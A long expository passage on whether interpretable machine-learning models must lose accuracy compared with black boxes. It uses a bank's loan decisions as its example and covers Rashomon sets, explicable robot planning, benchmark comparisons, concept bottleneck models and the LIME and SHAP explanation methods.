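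An interpretable subset never has a higher VC dimension than the full set, but simple models don't always learn more reliably, because √(*d*/*m*) only limits how bad the estimation error can be. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that even a set with an infinite VC dimension may have little effective flexibility on the data at hand. The bank can't tell from a model's size how badly it will overfit, and has to test the model on applications kept out of training.

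The limit on estimation error can even be higher for the simpler set. When the best model in a set makes almost no errors, the limit may shrink in proportion to *d*/*m* instead of its square root. Suppose *d* is 100 for the full set and 10 for the interpretable set, and the bank has *m* = 10,000 cases. If only the full set contains a nearly perfect model, the limit is 100/10,000 = 1% for the full set and √(10/10,000) ≈ 3.2% for the interpretable set, ignoring constants. The restriction then raises both the limit on estimation error and the approximation error.

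An interpretable model can also take longer to find. Suppose the bank wants a rule that approves anyone who meets at least one of three lists of conditions, for example "(employed and no missed payments) or (owns a home and not self-employed) or (has a guarantor and low debts)". Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form in reasonable time, even if one fits the data perfectly.

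The task becomes feasible if the answer can take a different form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements. An applicant must meet all of them, and any one of three facts is enough to meet each one. An algorithm can learn this kind of list efficiently, although it may need far more data. But if the application form has 50 yes-or-no entries, the algorithm has (2 × 50)³, or a million, possible requirements to choose from, and the officer may be unable to follow the resulting list. Dziugaite and colleagues use this textbook example to show that a restriction can make learning infeasible without excluding any accurate decision rule. The example describes a worst case, and analysts can often find good short rules in practice.

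These results assume that someone has classified models as interpretable or uninterpretable without looking at the training data. If the bank's analysts train twenty models and then call one interpretable because its reasons match the records they trained it on, the guarantees no longer apply. The analysis also doesn't account for degrees of interpretability, or for the possibility that an auditor can follow a model that an applicant can't.

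### Sets of nearly equal models

A bank may not care about losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation*, a 2024 analysis of trade-offs in machine learning, accordingly places the conflict between interpretability and accuracy in cases where no accurate model is interpretable, and measures the "price" of interpretability by the accuracy lost. Whether the two conflict then depends on how many models count as accurate and whether a simple one is among them.

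The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin θ of the lowest error in the full set:

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ

Researchers usually measure these errors on the training data, but the "true" Rashomon set uses the error on future cases. In the invented example, the true error is 10.0% for the best black box and 11.5% for the best rule list. The rule list is outside the true Rashomon set if the margin is one percentage point and inside it if the margin is two. Whether the bank faces a trade-off therefore depends partly on how large a difference in accuracy it considers important.

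*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) examines when such a set must contain a simple model. It defines the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models under consideration that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If someone picks 526 at random to serve as the simple models, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. When at least one is good, learning theory also bounds the gap between the lowest training error among the 526 and the lowest true error among all 100,000. After accounting for the risk of an unrepresentative training sample, this guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, reaching the same probability takes 5,156 simple models.

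Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real rule lists are not a random sample of black boxes, so they prove another result that replaces random sampling with two other assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. The second is that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it then contains several simple models, because every sufficiently large region within it includes at least one.

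Mathematicians have proved for many families of functions that simple ones can approximate complex ones. For example, a function with only ten values can match any score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. But the boundaries between those ten levels may be so irregular that no officer could tell which level an applicant belongs to. In these theorems, a model is "simple" if it comes from a smaller or less flexible set, even if a person can't follow it. The smoothness condition also suits approvals and refusals poorly, because a tiny change in a score near the cut-off can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

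The bank also cannot check directly whether the true Rashomon set includes a simple model, because that depends on future applications. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an indirect test, which is to train several different kinds of model, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and compare their accuracy. If the models perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, so searching for an accurate interpretable model is more likely to be worth the effort.

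Semenova and colleagues also suggest a way to decide how complex a model to use. They fitted increasingly complex decision trees or polynomials to each of 52 public datasets. At first, added complexity reduced the training error while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. Beyond a certain point, the error hardly improved but the ratio fell, because most of the newly available models performed poorly. This turning point was often a good place to stop. The pattern appeared in all 52 datasets, but the model at the turning point was not necessarily readable.

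### Why noisy data favours simple models

Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that can't be predicted from an application form, such as redundancy or divorce. In machine learning, this unpredictability is a form of label noise. It affects every model and makes the differences between them smaller.

Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of borrowers and another misclassifies 15%, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The better model is now wrong 26% of the time: 8% from original mistakes that remain and 18% from predictions that were correct before the reversals. By the same calculation, the other model is wrong 29% of the time. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so with a margin of four points, the weaker model is now in the Rashomon set, although it has not improved.

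Noise also affects which models analysts choose. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe the process in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from case to case. If the error rate is *e*, the variance is *e*(1 − *e*), which rises from 0.09 to about 0.19 when the error rate goes from 10% to 26%.
2. With more variation, the training sample becomes a less reliable guide to future cases, so models overfit more.
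3. Analysts notice this when they test models on data held back from training, and they switch to a simpler set of models.
4. In the simpler set, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do.

They proved the first step for several kinds of noise and supported the second with a theoretical limit on overfitting. For the third, they reversed randomly chosen outcomes in four real datasets and chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-back data. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree became. For the last step, they found in 19 datasets that the Rashomon ratio fell as models became more complex, and they proved this for certain decision trees.

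The high ratio in the last step compares simple models only with the best simple model, so it does not show that simple models match a black box. Analysts compare simple models with the black box in the third step, when they find that the simpler set does at least as well on held-back data. If they have enough data to keep the complex model from overfitting, as in the example with 100,000 cases, they may have no reason to switch.

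Semenova and colleagues also added noise without changing the set of models. In 12 datasets they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, repeated this 25 times at each level of noise, and counted all the good decision trees of limited depth. The number of good trees rose on average. In most datasets the good trees' predictions for individual cases also differed more from one another, but in FICO, a credit dataset, they differed about as much as before. Semenova and colleagues think this was most likely because the FICO data were already noisy.

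They call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and lending. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that noise makes a simple model more likely to do about as well. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight mathematical bounds. Reversing outcomes at random also only roughly imitates real noise, which may, for example, affect self-employed applicants more than salaried ones.

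The argument does not require the world to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) emphasises that analysts have to simplify their models to avoid fitting the noise, even when a complex process produced the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) goes further and concludes that a Rashomon effect caused by noise cannot occur together with a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, provided there is enough noise and simpler functions can represent the complex ones sufficiently well.

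The result depends heavily on the second requirement, which comes close to assuming that a good simple model exists. The 2025 paper also warns that problems without much noise may not show the Rashomon effect to the same extent. Predicting whether a borrower will repay in five years is noisy, but detecting a signature on a scanned form is not, because the answer is visible in the image. The theory therefore gives the bank more reason to look for an interpretable model for loan decisions than for signature detection. Only measurements on real data can show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on each task.

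### Explicable behaviour in robot planning

Researchers who program robots use "explicable" in a different sense. They call a robot's behaviour explicable when it matches what an observer expects, even if the observer couldn't say how the robot chose it. This sense applies to sequences of actions and doesn't cover who is responsible for them.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or smash the bulbs. If the robot can't move about easily, smashing the bulbs may be the cheapest plan by its own reckoning, but anyone watching would be alarmed. They therefore propose that the robot choose the plan that minimises

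cost of the plan + *w* × distance from the expected plan

where *w* is the weight given to the observer's expectations. Suppose a delivery robot has a route that costs 10 but lies at distance 4 from what people expect, while the expected route costs 12 and has distance 0. The totals are 10 + 4*w* and 12, so the robot takes the expected route once *w* exceeds 0.5. At that weight, people's expectations cost it an extra 2.

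*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) measures how much an agent's plan differs from the plan people expect in three ways: in its actions, in how those actions enable one another, and in the situations it passes through. If one plan consists of actions A, B, C and D and the other of A, B and E, they share two of five different actions, so the action distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. People then judge which actions in sample plans make sense to them, and a statistical model learns to predict these judgements from the three distances.

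Suppose a car turns left, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. An observer would expect the first two actions but not the third, which lowers the plan's score from 1 to 2/3. Because later actions can lower or raise the score, the planner can't just pick the most expected action at every step. Kulkarni and colleagues' planner therefore keeps searching for better plans after it finds one that works.

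Zhang's group infers people's expectations from labels instead of assuming them. Observers label each action with the task it seems to serve, and a program learns to predict the labels. An action with no label counts as inexplicable. The group tested the method on a robot that built towers from blocks, some of which were heavier than they looked. Avoiding the heavy blocks saved effort but could look like a detour. Thirteen people watched recordings of eight problems, each with two plans. They could assign a purpose to nearly all actions in the explicable plans, with an average score of 0.98, against 0.78 for the plans that took the least effort. They also rated the explicable plans as easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 against 6.92.

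Zhang and colleagues measured how much longer the plans became in a simulation with a rover, but not in the robot test. In the simulation, they used a version of the planner designed to make the next task easier for an observer to predict, which also made the plans more explicable. They put the extra length at about 10%, but across their six trials the increase ranged from 0.4% to 12% and averaged closer to 6.5%.

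*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) explains that predictability is a stricter requirement than explicability. A plan is explicable if it matches any plan the observer would consider sensible. If a robot has two equally reasonable routes to the kitchen, taking either is explicable, but the observer can't predict which one it will take until it passes the point where they split.

The inequality for interpretable models has a counterpart in planning, since the lowest-cost plan that people expect can't cost less than the lowest-cost plan overall. But the planner is given a description of its actions and their costs instead of learning one from a sample, so restricting it to expected plans can't offset the loss by reducing estimation error. An explicable plan can still be better in reality if the description is wrong. For example, a robot that assigns no cost to broken bulbs would do well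 to follow its owner's expectations.

### Explaining the plan instead of changing it

A robot may know something that its observer doesn't, such as that a corridor is blocked. It can then take the cheapest route and tell the observer about the corridor. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, include this option in the planning itself. They represent the observer's beliefs as a list of facts about the robot and its surroundings, and an explanation as a set of corrections to the list. After the corrections, the robot's plan must be the best one by the observer's own lights. The robot minimises

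number of corrections + *v* × extra cost of the plan

Here the weight *v* multiplies the robot's extra cost, so a higher *v* favours the lower-cost plan, whereas a higher *w* in Zhang's formula favours the expected one. Suppose the delivery robot must give two corrections to justify the route that costs 10, and none for the route that costs 12. The totals are 2 for the first route and 2*v* for the second, so the robot gives the corrections and takes the first route once *v* exceeds 1. If it has a poor radio connection, its designers can choose a lower *v* so that it communicates less and travels further.

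Explanations may be necessary even for the most explicable plan. In a simulated building collapse, a human commander has an old map and expects the robot to use a passage that rubble now blocks. The robot can clear rubble from another corridor and tell the commander only that the expected passage is blocked. Or it can take its optimal route through the collapsed walls, but it must then also report two new openings. A planner can therefore use an observer's expectations as a guide, but it still needs its own model.

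Chakraborti's group used this scenario in a study with 27 people, who judged whether routes on a map were the best available and could pay a few points for an explanation. The averages for the plans were:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the person | none | 16 |

Avoiding explanations altogether nearly tripled the cost, but the comparison is rough because the three averages don't all come from the same maps. The robot had less to explain with the compromise plan, but participants requested explanations for it about as often as for the lowest-cost plan, because both looked wrong on their maps. They asked about the expected plans less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of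 checking a route even when it is the best one.

The method assumes that the robot knows what the observer believes and that the observer can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. People often can't, and the formula leaves out the effort of understanding an explanation. Under these assumptions, the explanations accurately describe the robot's model, because each correction replaces one of the observer's beliefs with what the model contains. A bank's neural network has no comparable list of facts for correcting an officer's beliefs, so post-hoc explanations of it lack the same guarantee of accuracy.

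Explicable behaviour in the planners' sense also doesn't make a loan decision intelligible. If the bank's model refused exactly the applicants its officers expected it to refuse, the officers would see nothing to question. The model might still be counting the applicants' postcodes against them, and the officers might expect those refusals because they are prejudiced.

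## Measured accuracy of interpretable and black-box models

A bank has to train an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same records to find out whether it would lose accuracy by using the one its officers can follow. Researchers have made this comparison on hundreds of datasets. The gap in accuracy is often less than one percentage point when the data are a table of meaningful entries such as age and income, but it can be very large for images.

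### How to run the comparison

Suppose the bank has records of 100,000 past loans. Its analysts train both models on 80,000 of them and keep 20,000 for testing. They also tune each model by trying different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and keeping the best. They must tune using only the 80,000, because choosing settings by their test results would overstate the accuracy of whichever model was tried with the most settings.

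Tuning takes a lot of work. For *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tabular data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried 201 settings for most of their models and scored each setting on eight different splits of the training data. On small datasets, where luck matters more, they repeated the comparison up to 30 times. They also examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, very small or not real prediction tasks. If analysts try 200 settings for a neural network and one for a rule list, part of the accuracy gap they measure comes from unequal tuning. Supporters of interpretable models can make the same mistake by tuning their preferred models more than the black-box ones.

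The choice of metric matters too. If 94% of borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is 94% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which here is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A comparison can also rank models correctly but overstate how well they all perform. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten kinds of model trained to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. With all 39 survey answers, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89. Two of those answers, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, are often consequences of a heart attack,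 so they can reveal the outcome the models are supposed to identify. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, but the ten models stayed within 0.005 of each other with or without them.

### The pneumonia model

In a 1990s project, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. They still considered the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. Another model in the project, which learned readable rules from the data, had made asthma look protective. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

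Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), who tell this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

The log-odds are a rescaled probability. Each curve can take any shape, so risk may stay level until age 65 and then climb steeply, and a doctor can inspect the curve as a graph. The version tested, a GA²M, also adds terms for selected pairs of factors, which can be drawn as heat maps. On the records of about 14,000 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression reached 0.843, which suggests that the type of model explained only part of the gap in the 1990s.

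The graphs showed the asthma effect immediately. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also received extra care. Doctors could redraw or delete a misleading curve without retraining the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding the missing factor that is correlated with asthma and retraining the model so that the asthma curve no longer includes that factor's effect.

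The AUROC doesn't measure the benefit of these discoveries. Correcting the asthma curve might lower it, because the patients in the test data had received the same extra care. The benefit also depends on someone noticing the problem. Any doctor would question the asthma curve, but a doctor could miss a wrong curve that looks plausible.

### A three-rule list and a commercial score

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company that sells it keeps the method secret. CORELS is a program that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

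share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

and can prove that no better list exists among those it considers. With *λ* = 0.005, the program adds a rule only if it corrects more than five errors per 1,000 people. Using data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Florida, it produced a list that predicts reoffending within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
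- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts that everyone else will not reoffend.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy across ten test sets of 66.5% for rule lists like this one, which a defendant could check in a minute, and 66.0% for the secret COMPAS score. The difference is well below the standard deviation between test sets, which was nearly two points, so COMPAS had no visible advantage in accuracy.

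The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because CORELS learned from people in the same dataset, whereas COMPAS was ready-made. The researchers also had to convert COMPAS's ten-point scale into yes-or-no predictions, and they counted scores of five and above as a yes. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. Anyone can see that the CORELS list relies on age and previous offences and argue about whether it should, but being readable did not make the list fairer.

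### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers of CORELS, concludes from such cases that developers should build interpretable models for important decisions instead of adding explanations to black boxes (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation as the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which.

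Rudin's argument would be much weaker if interpretable models made many more mistakes than black-box models, but she thinks they usually don't when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Analysts who understand a model can also find and correct errors in the data, so the interpretable model may be more accurate. She thinks the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability persists partly because companies can sell a secret model but would struggle to charge for a model that consists of three rules.

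Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising and handwriting recognition, where a few errors hardly matter. For high-stakes decisions, the paper says one should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and it criticizes most people for never trying to build one.

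This claim is hard to test because, if an interpretable model loses a comparison, Rudin can reply that a more determined analyst would have found a better model. But a bank with two analysts and a deadline needs to know what ordinary effort achieves. Individual successes such as CORELS don't show this, because researchers choose which cases to publish.

### Results on many datasets

One comparison on 90 public datasets limited interpretable models to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven weighted factors, which is a strict standard for what people can follow. It tested these small models against neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of the same simple models. The best black box outperformed the best small model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%), and the small model did at least as well on the other 28.

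The accuracy gap was small for most datasets and very large for a few, and on some the small model was much more accurate. Black boxes had a bigger advantage when no straight line could separate the two classes. Their advantage was smaller when the data contained more irrelevant information, which fits the theory that noise makes simple models more competitive.

The comparison also included small models trained to imitate the best black box, using its predictions in place of the real outcomes. This made the small models slightly more accurate on average, mainly on the datasets where the black box had been more accurate than they were, possibly because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise. A bank could use a black box this way during development without ever using it to decide a case.

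The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which makes both kinds look more accurate than they would be on new cases. Some of the 90 datasets were simulated, and a model can score higher on simulated data simply because it resembles the formula that generated them.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, examined only two tasks, but more closely. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose which to inspect. Both tasks had resources for only a quarter of the cases, so they also measured precision among the top 25%, meaning the share of the model's highest-ranked cases that were correct.

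| | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best interpretable model | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Baseline without learning | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The models' accuracy differed by about one point in both tasks, but for houses the black box's precision was seven points higher, a gap that accuracy alone would not have shown. If the assessors inspected a quarter of all 21,613 houses, this gap would mean about 380 more well-chosen inspections.

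The table also fits the statistician David Hand's older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, as reported in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). If predictive power means the improvement in accuracy over the baseline, the interpretable models achieved 92% of the black-box models' improvement for pupils and 93% for houses.

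### Whether people understand "interpretable" models

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the supposedly interpretable models better. For each task, they recruited 168 people who worked in the relevant field, education or real estate. Each participant saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, with a list of each model's most important features. They then predicted the model's output for a particular pupil or house and named the feature that was most important overall.

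On average, people did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and they found these models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary. People who saw a linear regression had trouble applying the formula to a single case. In the education task, people were best at predicting the output of a black box without further explanation.

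Bell and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. The most accurate black box for houses was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, but the participants saw a random forest, whose precision of 0.78 equaled the decision tree's. People can also predict a model's output without being able to find its faults. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could have guessed most of the network's predictions correctly without discovering its error about asthma. And the participants had nothing at stake and spent about ten minutes on the survey, whereas a loan officer could learn to read a rule list over months.

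Still, the experiment is a reason to define "interpretable" by what a person could do with a model rather than by the model's type. People may need training before they can do it.

### Additive models and foundation models

Recent comparisons include stronger interpretable and black-box models. The best-known of the interpretable ones is the explainable boosting machine, a GA²M that learns its curves from many small decision trees. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

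Accuracy also depends on the type of interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best. For choosing between two classes, such as approving or refusing a loan, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably show which one would be, so the bank would have to try several. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

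The strongest new black boxes are tabular foundation models. The first well-known one, TabPFN, learned only from artificial tables (*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, 2026). The bank gives it past loans and the new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. Boosted trees had long been the strongest black boxes for tables, but *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate.

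That advantage nearly disappeared in the heart survey. Without the two leaking answers, the best foundation model had an AUROC of 0.8440, the explainable boosting machine 0.8430, and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the readable model to look for unfairness. With a single cut-off, it detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. They traced the difference to the terms involving sex. Editing these terms and adjusting the starting score for each sex reduced the gap from about 13 points to one, but slightly increased false alarms. Giving each sex its own cut-off worked about as well and also closed the gap for XGBoost, a black-box model, so the repair did not require a readable model.

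In other comparisons, interpretable models do fall behind. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, which the paper describes as a real loss. By contrast, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a large benchmark. It also reports an advantage for additive models when the test data differ systematically from the training data. This matters to a bank whose applicants change during a recession, but most comparisons, including TabArena, test only on data that resemble the training data.

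Some developers try to make the foundation models themselves more readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of the network so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is 1 if that past borrower defaulted and 0 if not. An officer could see that a refusal rested mainly on six earlier borrowers and pull their files. But the rest of the network still determines which borrowers count as similar, and the officer can't see why those six do. On 55 datasets, the altered models did about as well as other foundation models.

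### Images and text

Additive models and rule lists need inputs that are meaningful on their own. An officer can interpret a curve for income, but not one for the brightness of the pixel in row 212, column 340, because moving the camera slightly puts a different part of the scene there. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with small photographs of ten kinds of object, logistic regression on the raw pixels classifies about 40% of the photographs correctly, while good neural networks exceed 95%. The logistic regression model isn't readable either, since it consists of thousands of pixel weights.

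Text lies in between, because single words carry some meaning. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) correctly classified 91% of film reviews as positive or negative with a linear model whose only inputs were which words and word pairs occurred. Neural networks trained on large amounts of text later exceeded 95%. In the linear model, a person can see that "dull" counted against a film, although nobody could read the full list of word pairs.

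### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model tries to give images the meaningful features they lack. It works in two stages. One network looks at a photograph of a bird and estimates named concepts, such as whether the wing is black or the bill is hooked. A second, usually simple, model then predicts the species from these estimates alone:

image → concepts → label

If the model calls a crow a blackbird, a person can see that it misjudged the bill, correct that entry and get a new answer. The designers need training images that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the species.

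In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 200 bird species. An ordinary network was wrong about 17.5% of the time. The concept model was wrong about 24% of the time when they trained its two stages separately and 20% when they trained them together. On X-rays of arthritic knees, where the concepts were features that radiologists already use for grading, it was at least as accurate as the ordinary network. So the loss of accuracy depends on whether the named concepts contain the information the task requires. If two species differ only in a marking that is missing from the list, the second stage can't distinguish them.

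Training both stages together raises accuracy partly because the first stage can pass on other information through its concept estimates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. It might report 0.91 for "black wing" when the bird is on a rock and 0.94 when it is on water, and the second stage could learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage too. It makes the explanation less faithful, because the "black wing" estimate no longer reflects only whether the wing is black.

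Later concept bottleneck models lost less accuracy and needed less labelling. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used a language model to propose the concepts and a network trained on captioned images to detect them, so nobody had to label concepts by hand. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, their model's accuracy was about 72%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network it was built on. For birds, the gap was between two and three percentage points. Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, closed the gap on several tasks by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. The longer representation has more room for information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

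### The gap by type of data

| Data | Advantage of the black box |
|---|---|
| Tables with meaningful features | None for COMPAS over CORELS; about 1 point of accuracy in Bell and colleagues; 0.001 of AUROC in Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Tables, less favourable cases | 0.017 of AUROC in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*; 7 points of precision for houses; very large on a few of the 90 datasets |
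| Text, compared with a model that counts words | About 5 points for film reviews |
| Images, compared with a concept bottleneck model | None for knee X-rays; 2 to 4 points for birds and ImageNet in the better versions |
| Images, compared with a simple model of the pixels | More than 50 points on CIFAR-10 |

The findings for tabular data seem to conflict. Kruschel and colleagues find no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but on TabArena's first leaderboard the best model, a black box, had an Elo rating of 1,569 and the explainable boosting machine had 1,292. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a model that leads by *D* points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of direct comparisons, or about 83% for this lead of 277 points. Black boxes have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a 2026 ranking in which a foundation model rated 1,676 came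 only eleventh out of 99 methods.

Most of the conflict disappears after separating how often a model wins from how much it wins by. Elo ratings measure only how often, so a lead of 0.001 on the heart survey would count as much as a lead of 0.1. A black box can therefore win four comparisons in five by margins too small for most users to notice. The explainable boosting machine also has a strong Elo rating, which implies that it should beat a random forest with standard settings, rated 1,000, about 84% of the time.

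The disagreement about foundation models is harder to resolve. *TabTune* reports that they beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 points, but in the heart survey the best foundation model and the best boosted trees were only 0.0001 apart. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, because Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models did best on small datasets, and the heart survey was large. A bank with 2,000 past loans may therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a readable model than a bank with 200,000, although simple models are supposed to have an advantage over ordinary black boxes on small samples. Foundation models are an exception because they have already learned typical patterns from millions of artificial tables.

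## Tests of explanations added to black-box models

A bank that adds post-hoc explanations to a black-box model loses no accuracy, but the explanations may be false without anyone noticing. Researchers have tested the most popular methods for false explanations, and several did badly.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a black box's score for a case by fitting a simple formula to its scores for altered copies of that case. LIME makes the copies by deleting random words from a document or greying out random patches of a photograph. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at distance 2*σ* has a weight of 0.02. For a document, the formula is a weighted sum of a few words,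 and the words' weights in that sum are the explanation.

In one test, a black box sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden. The black box had classified a post partly by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

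Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME is faithful near the case it explains. Even there, a weighted sum can fail if the model's score is strongly nonlinear. The chosen features may also be unsuitable. For example, greying out patches can't reveal that a model recognises old photographs by their sepia tone, because the tone is in every patch. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies, and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random choice of copies as another source of error, since two runs on the same loan application may produce different reasons.

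### SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that economists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction and measure how the prediction changes as they add each of the applicant's features.

Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, and predicts a 10% risk of default on average. For this applicant it predicts 18% if the program knows only her income, 14% if it knows only her debt, and 30% if it knows both. The contribution of each feature depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

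| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 18 − 10 = 8 points | 30 − 18 = 12 points |
| Debt first | 30 − 14 = 16 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 12 points | 8 points |

The two values add up to 20 points, which is the difference between her predicted risk and the average. With *M* features, the general formula is

*φ*ᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

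Here *f*(*S*) is the prediction based only on the features in *S*. With two features, both weights are ½. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so programs usually use a sample of them.

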